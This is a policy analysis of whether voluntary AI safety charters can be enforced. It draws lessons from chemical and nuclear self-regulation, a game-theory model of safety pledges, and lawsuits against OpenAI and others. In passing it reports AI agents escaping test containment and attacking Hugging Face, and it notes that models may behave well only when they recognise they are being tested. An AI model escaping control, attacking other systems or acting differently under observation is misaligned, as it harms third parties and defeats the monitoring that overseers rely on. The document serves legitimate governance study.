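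Adobe's customers were protecting their own work, but the people at risk from a frontier model may not be its developer's customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which did not have to be a customer to be a target, and people harmed by an engineered virus could not put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription they never had. Customers are therefore likely to insist on privacy and reliability, but less likely to pay more for protection against a disaster that would mostly affect other people.

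### Fellow signatories

Rival developers have the technical skill to recognise a breach and a commercial reason to publicise it. They can also run safety tests on each other's released models and publish the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Mascellino reported that the companies in the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. At those meetings, a signatory could ask another to explain a missing audit.

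Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. An OpenAI researcher called its approach to safety irresponsible, and an Anthropic researcher called the release reckless. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release. The criticism may have helped, though xAI could have been planning to publish one anyway. The researchers were speaking for themselves, and their employers did not formally accuse xAI of breaking its Seoul commitments.

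Companies have reasons to be less vocal than their researchers about a rival's breach. A developer that accuses a rival invites scrutiny of its own record, and few developers have a perfect one. It may also gain more by copying the breach than by punishing it, which OpenAI's competitor clause allows in some cases.

Nvidia is the signatory with the most power over the others, because it sells them chips. In theory, it could refuse to supply a company that ignored its auditor. But Nvidia would lose a major customer, and if several signatories agreed to punish another, they might break antitrust law.

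A milder penalty would be to suspend or expel the company from the charter, which would at least stop it from using its signature to reassure customers and legislators. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call has a procedure for this, so a company that broke its promises could still attend meetings on best practices.

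## What have voluntary codes in other industries achieved?

The American chemical industry's trade association could expel members that ignored its safety code, but it expelled none in the code's first decade. Members cut their pollution no faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer accidents. Nuclear power companies built a stricter system, with regular inspections and a government regulator behind it, and their plants became much more reliable. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few leading firms, but it lacks a comparable regulator and good measures of danger.

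### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The association required all its members to adopt it.

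The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

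To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that factories had to file with the US government between 1987 and 1996. Their study covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected from a factory of its size in the same line of business.

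Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and from 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after the programme began than before.

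Firms that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that researchers can't see. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work that membership requires. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although it has faced no local pressure. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is then more likely to be an effect of membership.

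A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

The exact figure is uncertain. The method assumes that a clean-up in New Jersey doesn't help Dow with one in Louisiana, but companies sometimes reuse technology. An earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no significant effect on average, though some calculations showed pollution rising by 7% to 9%. But none of these results suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

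Membership might increase pollution if it reduces outside pressure. King and Lenox described the code as a possible "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry adopted the code.

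### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists found a much better result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a 69% reduction. The estimate covers accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

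In the raw figures, however, members' plants had the higher accident rate. The economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for other plants. The benefit appears only after adjusting for the kinds of firm that joined. The main estimate implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate elsewhere, which is hard to believe. A simpler method, matching similar plants, put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the smaller estimate is more plausible.

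Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explained the difference by how much companies gained from keeping each promise and how much they had to spend. Accidents can lead to legal claims and higher insurance costs, and workers want to avoid them. Managers can often make a plant safer by paying more attention to safety. The programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually required expensive equipment, and companies gained little by releasing less of the chemicals that the law did not restrict.

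By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI charter is more likely to lead a developer to stop its agents from damaging the developer's own computers than to lead it to delay a popular model that might help a stranger attack someone else.

### What outside certification changed

Critics of Responsible Care wanted somebody other than the companies to check compliance. In 1992, a campaign group telephoned 192 members' facilities to ask nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) reported in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996 and made independent certification compulsory from 2005, with renewal required every three years.

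Third-party certification had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants belonging to members and non-members between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though serious accidents are rare, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

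In their earlier paper, Li and colleagues suggested that companies already had enough reason to prevent accidents, and that the rest of the industry might have caught up with members. Another likely reason is that the certifiers examined management practices. A company could have an excellent procedure for meeting a modest pollution target, and an honest certifier would approve it. The White House Accord's external auditors could have the same problem, since each company sets the standards they will check.

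### How nuclear operators police one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute, Rees described its success as surprising. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could ruin all the companies.

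INPO inspected each site every 24 months, for five to six weeks at a time, Oil & Gas Journal reported. The institute borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities, and in 2006 it borrowed more than 600. These inspectors know how a reactor should run and can take good ideas back to their own plants. After each inspection, INPO gives the company a written report and a numerical rating, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

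These ratings are kept secret from the public. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that rival chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session every year. Those with weak plants have to explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," the head of one large utility said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

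If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can go to the company's board and then suspend its membership. The industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's evaluations, and a suspended company could find it hard to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a company.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut a plant down. King and Lenox reported that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quoted Rees, who called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's executives can be polite to a stubborn utility because both sides know the NRC could shut its plant down.

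Safety and reliability improved. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The figures come from INPO, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. The system has also failed at times. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a badly corroded reactor lid, and INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture.

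Utilities also had a financial reason to cooperate. An INPO executive estimated that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Newer companies are less convinced. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026.

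The NRC planned to inspect plants less often, and its chair justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Voluntary safety work can therefore weaken regulation even after a law has passed. In the forestalling model, it can also prevent a law from passing.

### A model of promises with and without sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when breaking a promise should carry a penalty. In its model, two AI developers race to complete 100 steps of work and win a prize of 10,000. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or cut corners, which costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps.

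Each round, the developers also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize, which is split if there is a tie. But a developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

Suppose cutting corners carries a 60% chance of disaster. If two developers both stay safe, each gets half the prize, worth 50 a round over 100 rounds, plus 2 a round from the market, minus 1 for the cost of safety, which comes to 51. If only one cuts corners, it finishes in about 67 rounds and wins the whole prize, worth 150 a round. Adding 2.4 from the market brings its total to 152.4. It has only a 40% chance of keeping this, so it can expect about 61 a round, compared with 51 if both stay safe.

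| Average earnings per round at 60% risk | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works safely** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 61 | 30.8 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both developers cut corners and earn 30.8. Promises change nothing if nobody can punish a developer for breaking them, because it can promise to be safe, cut corners anyway and earn 61.

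Han and colleagues therefore added an optional commitment to work safely, which takes effect only if both developers agree to it. This gives five strategies:

- commit and keep the promise, but never punish a cheat;
- commit, keep the promise and punish a cheat;
- commit and then cut corners;
- refuse to commit and cut corners;
- refuse to commit but work safely anyway.

Developers following the first two strategies cut corners if their rival refuses to commit, which protects them from being left behind.

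The sanction slows down a developer that breaks its promise. In one version, the other developer imposes the sanction and loses some of its own speed. In another, an outside institution imposes it. If the sanction takes away one step per round, the developer that cheats advances only 0.5 steps per round and loses the race to a safe rival. At 60% risk, it then earns about 0.5 per round, compared with the 51 it would have earned by keeping its promise.

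A regulator could instead slow down everyone who cuts corners, whether or not they promised anything. That works equally well when the chance of disaster is 60%, but when it is only 10%, two developers that cut corners earn 69.3 each, more than the 51 they would earn by working safely.

| Rule | Earnings per developer at 60% risk | Earnings per developer at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes broken promises | 30.8: both cut corners | 69.3: both cut corners |
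| Punish all corner-cutting | 51: both work safely | 51: both work safely |
| Punish only broken promises | 51: both commit and keep their word | 69.3: both refuse to commit and cut corners |

The last rule does best because developers can choose the option that suits the risk, and a regulator doesn't have to know the risk in advance. The table leaves out any small cost of making a commitment. Han and colleagues found the same general pattern when they modelled 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. They also found that cheats can survive if punishing them slows the punisher too much.

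### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. "Better" in the table means better for the two developers. If a disaster could also kill people or damage other companies' systems, cutting corners might be terrible for society even at 10% risk, and a rule that let developers opt out would allow it.

The model also favors speed because it uses earnings per round. At 10% risk, two developers that cut corners earn about 4,620 each over the whole race, while two safe ones earn 5,100 each. Cutting corners earns more per round only because the race ends sooner. Comparing earnings per round makes sense if another equally valuable race can start at once, but not if developers are competing for a single prize, as some people think they are with highly capable AI.

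Developers in the model can also see when a rival cheats, and the penalty always follows. If detection were uncertain, a developer would gain from cheating at 60% risk whenever its chance of being caught and slowed down from the start was below about one in six. At lower levels of risk, the chance of detection would have to be higher to deter cheating.

Finally, making the commitment is voluntary, but it is binding afterwards. The White House Accord and the Paris Call have no penalties, so they belong in the first row of the table. The model is a reason to add sanctions to such charters rather than rely on them as they are.

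### Which conditions do AI developers share?

According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, self-regulation tends to work when there is an outside threat, a clear and impartial check on compliance, and a forum for agreeing on new rules. King and Lenox added that there were fewer nuclear power companies than chemical companies, and that they faced less economic competition from each other.

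| Condition | Chemicals | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No: about 1,500, of which 160 were members in 1996 | Yes: 27 INPO members in 2007 | Yes: perhaps a dozen leading developers |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Partial |
| Measurable harm | Yes, for toxic emissions | Yes, including early warning signs | Only partly |
| Credible regulator | Yes, but not for the code itself | Yes, with power to close a plant | Not at federal level in the United States |

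The most encouraging similarity is the small number of firms. The leading American developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in person, and several have done so at the White House. But Chinese developers and companies that publish their models' weights may stay outside an American scheme, just as some reactor start-ups have stayed outside INPO.

AI developers partly share a reputation. A serious accident at one could bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller accident might send that developer's customers to a rival. Utilities have had less to gain from one another's failures, so they can share safety information more easily. Oil & Gas Journal predicted that oil companies would worry about trade secrets and antitrust law if they inspected one another, and AI developers would have the same worries.

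Safety is harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor's emergency shutdowns are easy to count, and they can reveal a badly run plant long before anyone is hurt. A frontier model, however, may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers could still count some warning signs, such as how often agents get out of test environments and how long staff take to notice. Inspectors could then compare companies on these measures as well as on their paperwork. The chemical industry's experience suggests that an AI charter would also need targets, because chemical companies had good emissions data but didn't have to cut emissions by any particular amount.

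The biggest difference from nuclear power is that no American federal agency licenses frontier models or can shut down a developer's operations as the NRC can shut down a reactor. An AI version of INPO could rank the companies and embarrass their chief executives, and an insurer could charge the worst ones more. But if a developer put up with both, the inspectors would have no regulator to report it to.

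## Can a court or regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

Even without a federal licensing agency, American courts can sometimes hold an AI developer to a voluntary promise. A judge may act if the promise misled customers or investors, became part of a contract, or helps to show that the company was careless, but won't normally order a company to honour a charter just because it signed one. State prosecutors and private plaintiffs have tried several of these arguments against AI developers. As of early December 2026, no court or jury had found in any of the cases described here that a developer broke a safety commitment.

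| Legal route | Who may sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, or someone the parties meant to benefit | Compensation, and occasionally performance |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on the promise | Compensation, often only for money spent in reliance |
| Federal deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An end to the practice; fines mainly for repeat breaches |
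| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property | Changes in conduct and repayment; penalties only in prosecutors' cases |
| Securities fraud | Investors who bought or sold, and the federal authorities | Damages and penalties |
| Charitable purpose | The attorney general, trustees and some donors | Return of assets, removal of directors |
| Negligence | People the company harmed | Compensation |

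### Contract and reliance

A contract needs reasonably definite terms, an intention to be legally bound, and consideration (each side gives or promises something in exchange). The White House Accord probably lacks the last two. The six companies received no payment, licence or legal protection for agreeing to the four layers of checks. A signatory could also cite Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" as evidence that nobody expected a court to enforce it.

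Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without consideration. In California, the promise must be clear, and the person must rely on it reasonably and foreseeably and lose something as a result. Suppose a developer tells a hospital in writing that an outside laboratory will test its next model before the hospital has to switch to it. The hospital spends $200,000 preparing, then learns that the developer cancelled the test and that the hospital can't safely use the model. The hospital has a fair claim for the $200,000. Someone who only read the White House Accord has no such claim, because they spent nothing and the companies made no specific promise to them.

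Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise as a contract, even for an insider. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, and sued in 2024 over its shift from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. Its leaders had assured him by email that they wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. The court still dismissed his express contract claim in 2025, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. Musk later dropped a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract, and argued instead that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself at his expense. A member of the public trying to enforce the Seoul commitments would have much less evidence of a contract than Musk had.

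A customer can avoid these problems by copying the promise into its own contract, though it can't then sue on behalf of anyone else.

### What counts as deception under federal law?

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and it applies to promises that no law required a company to make. Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC has to show three things:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something likely to mislead.
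2. It would mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. It has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which closely parallel AI charters. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking promises about users' data. Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated that order. A company may therefore pay little for a first broken promise, but the resulting order can make later ones very expensive.

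The FTC has also acted on claims about AI. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

The biggest obstacle is that private parties, such as customers and safety groups, can't sue under Section 5, even if the FTC decides not to act. Because Trump opposes strict regulation, a federal case against a leading developer over a broken pledge looks unlikely for now. A future FTC could still bring one based on statements that companies are making today.

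### Two promises under the deception test

Suppose a developer writes "We will test externally before release" and "We are committed to safety" on the page where it sells access to its models. It then releases a model that no outsider has tested. A medical clinic subscribes after reading the page.

| Question | "We will test externally before release" | "We are committed to safety" |
|---|---|---|
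| Is it likely to mislead? | Yes. The clinic will assume that an outsider has tested the model | Probably not by itself. The developer has a safety team and ran its own tests |
| Would a reasonable customer rely on it as a fact? | Yes. It describes a particular act and when it will happen | Probably not. Most companies make similar claims |
| Is it material? | Probably. A clinic might choose a tested model over an untested one | Hard to show. It doesn't help the clinic to compare products |
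| What would prove it false? | The release date and the lack of any outside test | Perhaps proof that the company did almost no safety work |

A promise about the future isn't false merely because the company later fails to keep it. For example, the developer might have booked a testing laboratory that then went bankrupt. But once the untested model is on sale, the first sentence gives customers a false impression of the present, whatever the developer intended. The developer could avoid this by correcting the page before release.

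Courts call claims like the second sentence "puffery", or praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Context can change the result. If the developer wrote "We are committed to safety, which is why independent experts examine every model", the sentence would also make a factual claim that the FTC could check.

Even under the specific promise, the developer might pay a consultant to try the model for an afternoon and call that an external test. The FTC could reply that customers would expect something more thorough, but the two sides would then be arguing about what "test" means. Adding "where appropriate", as the Paris signatories did in their promise on independent evaluation, would make the FTC's case even harder.

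Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer's lawyer who sees both sentences in a draft will probably ask to delete the first. The December deadlines under the White House Accord are unusually useful because they make a false claim easier to identify. If a signatory tells customers in January that it has hired an external auditor when it has not, its statement is plainly false.

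### Nike and corporate statements about conduct

AI developers often make their promises at summits and in policy papers rather than in advertisements. They could argue that these promises are political speech, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002).

Critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse and low pay in its suppliers' factories. Nike answered in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's consumer laws, alleging that some of Nike's answers were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation.

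The court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. It treated the statements as commercial speech because they were factual claims by a business about its own operations, aimed at potential customers. California could therefore penalise Nike if the claims were false or misleading. No court decided whether they were. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on the main question, and Nike settled by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories.

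Under this reasoning, a developer could safely argue in a newspaper that every company should test its models, but it would take a legal risk by falsely writing "we test every model before release". A letter to a governor about a bill is a harder case because its intended reader isn't a customer, though a company that also publishes the letter may be trying to reassure customers. *Kasky* is a Californian decision that other courts need not follow, but most leading American developers are based in the state.

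Kasky didn't claim he had bought shoes because of Nike's statements. He couldn't bring the same suit today, because in 2004 California voters limited private claims under the unfair competition law to people who have lost money or property. Public prosecutors don't face this limit.

### California and Florida against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used that law against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The case is the clearest attempt so far to penalise a frontier developer for what it told the public about its safety practices.

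California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", that its monitoring was robust, and that its test environments were strong enough to contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Its second claim, for public nuisance, concerns the danger to the public and could succeed even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

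Voluntary promises are central to the deception claim, although Bonta emphasises OpenAI's own statements rather than a joint pledge like the Seoul commitments. His evidence on monitoring may be fairly strong, because OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. That would be hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight. The claim about internal policies may be harder to prove, because OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework probably did not require that monitoring for the models involved. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words and on any internal policies the state obtains.

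Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. Leaving out the others would be deceptive if OpenAI had led people to think its list was complete, but Bonta's argument would be weaker if the company had presented the 27 as examples.

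In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quoted OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point is a reasonable defence against the charge of carelessness but not against the charge of deception, because a company can face the same problem as its rivals and still describe its precautions inaccurately.

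California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and to change how it operates. Such an order could matter more than the money, because if a judge required OpenAI to monitor all its tests, failing to do so would be contempt of court.

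Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of safety while "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT was safe. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight more states sued on 14 October, also alleging that OpenAI presented the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

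These state claims also involve safety assurances, but about the product consumers use, which makes it easier to show that the assurances were material. A parent who believes a chatbot is safe for children may let a child use it, whereas few subscribers choose a chatbot because of how its developer contains experimental models. OpenAI will probably answer that "safe" is too general to be false. The states will need to connect the word to more specific claims or to dangers that OpenAI knew about and did not disclose.

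### Promises to investors

Investors can sue for securities fraud under federal Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement in buying or selling, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume that investors relied on the market price, which reflects the company's public statements.

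Courts don't treat vague optimism as a promise. Hewlett-Packard had a code of ethics and publicly stressed its high standards, but its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had violated the code. The share price fell and investors sued. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because the code was "inherently aspirational" and did not amount to a promise that everyone would obey it. An AI developer could make much the same argument about a charter of general principles, such as the Dumfries House Principles.

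An explosion at one of Massey Energy's coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. The company had told investors that safety came first and had published accident rates to support the claim. Investors sued, alleging that those rates were false. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it falsely told investors that outsiders had tested all its models, and its share price collapsed when they found out.

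The law is stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic warns in its documents that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. This warning makes it difficult for an investor to claim later that Anthropic hid the risk.

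But a warning can mislead if the company describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this basis. Alphabet had warned that privacy failures could damage its business without mentioning a flaw in Google+ that it had already discovered. A developer would have the same problem if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape from a test when it already knew of several escapes.

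This route protects investors rather than the public. If a broken promise makes a company more profitable and nobody finds out, the shareholders lose nothing.

### Musk and OpenAI's charitable purpose

OpenAI began as a charity, which gives its early promises more legal weight than Google's or Meta's. A charity can't use money given for one purpose to pursue an entirely different one. In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the three elements of a charitable trust: the donor's intention to create a trust, trust property, and a charitable purpose.

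Musk argued that his donations created such a trust and that OpenAI broke it by becoming a profit-making company that kept its technology closed. OpenAI answered that the donations came without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting. Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" in 2025 when she refused to block OpenAI's conversion before trial, Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

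She nevertheless ruled that Musk could sue as a donor, and sent the dispute to trial. Her order also shows that lawsuits can give outsiders the kind of direct evidence they almost never get about whether a company meant what it promised. Musk's lawyers had obtained the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a profit-making company with a social purpose.)

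Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. He still asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise (Fortune, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

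Musk's case therefore centered on a voluntary promise about OpenAI's structure and openness. Although the founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", the trial was not about whether OpenAI's models were safe, and the judge kept out arguments about human extinction.

The time limit could cause trouble for other plaintiffs too. OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, and Musk had three years to sue once he knew or should have known of the breach. He argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's investment in 2023, the Daily Journal reported. If a developer weakens a safety commitment a little every year, a plaintiff may not have suffered any harm after the first revision and may be too late to sue by the fifth.

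State attorneys general are better placed than donors because the law makes them responsible for supervising charities. They have no comparable power over a developer that was never a charity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their power to obtain conditions. These included requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions on safety and security, and allowing a safety committee to halt a model's release. OpenAI had already announced something similar voluntarily, but it now had to answer to the two attorneys general for it.

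### When a pledge is evidence of carelessness

A person who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. A voluntary promise can help show what reasonable care was, though the claim doesn't require one.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family learns that the developer had signed the White House Accord, which requires companies to keep their models from hacking into other systems, and that it had ignored a broken alarm for months. The family's lawyer could show the jury the accord as evidence that leading developers knew about the danger and considered controls against it reasonable. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful enough, or that it would have been careless even if it had followed the accord fully. In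 *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can fall behind in its precautions.

A company that undertakes to protect people may also take on a legal duty to them. If it promises to warn hospitals about attacks by its AI agents, and a hospital reduces its own monitoring as a result, the company may be liable for failing to send the warning. A promise to the public at large is a weaker basis for liability, since the hospital would need to show that it relied on the promise or that the company's carelessness increased the danger.

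Causation is often the main obstacle. If the developer had promised to hire an auditor and didn't, the family would have to show that an auditor would probably have found the broken alarm and that the company would have fixed it. Financial losses without injury or property damage are also hard to recover in negligence. Nobody can sue in negligence until the harm has happened, which is too late for the worst risks that charters are supposed to address.

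Plaintiffs in two pending suits over ChatGPT use the company's own words. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Altman's reply to a departing safety researcher who criticised the company's priorities: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". The plaintiffs call this hollow and allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week. Altman's statement alone would probably be too vague to support a claim. It is more useful alongside the testing allegation, which a court can check against OpenAI's records.

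In the other suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. Her claims include negligence and failure to warn. If her account is true, OpenAI knew of a danger to a particular person, which is stronger evidence of carelessness than a broken public pledge.

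### Can executives' warnings stop development?

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) described the suit as a response to recent attacks by AI agents and to the companies' own statements about the danger. The suit relies on the same unfair competition law as Bonta's case, but the plaintiffs want only an order to stop, not money.

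In the introduction to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on warnings about AI rather than on broken promises, which are not the main basis of the suit. They cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They argue that the companies know they can't control their systems and continue anyway.

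The plaintiffs name five practices as unlawful, including AI that improves itself and the development of superintelligence, Bot Mutiny reported the next day. No company had yet filed a response, and no court had ruled. The plaintiffs face at least two serious obstacles. First, they must show that they have lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023 by accepting staff time spent fighting a harmful practice as a loss. Second, they must persuade a judge to halt the work of five large companies when Congress has not done so, and a judge could well decide that this is a question for legislators.

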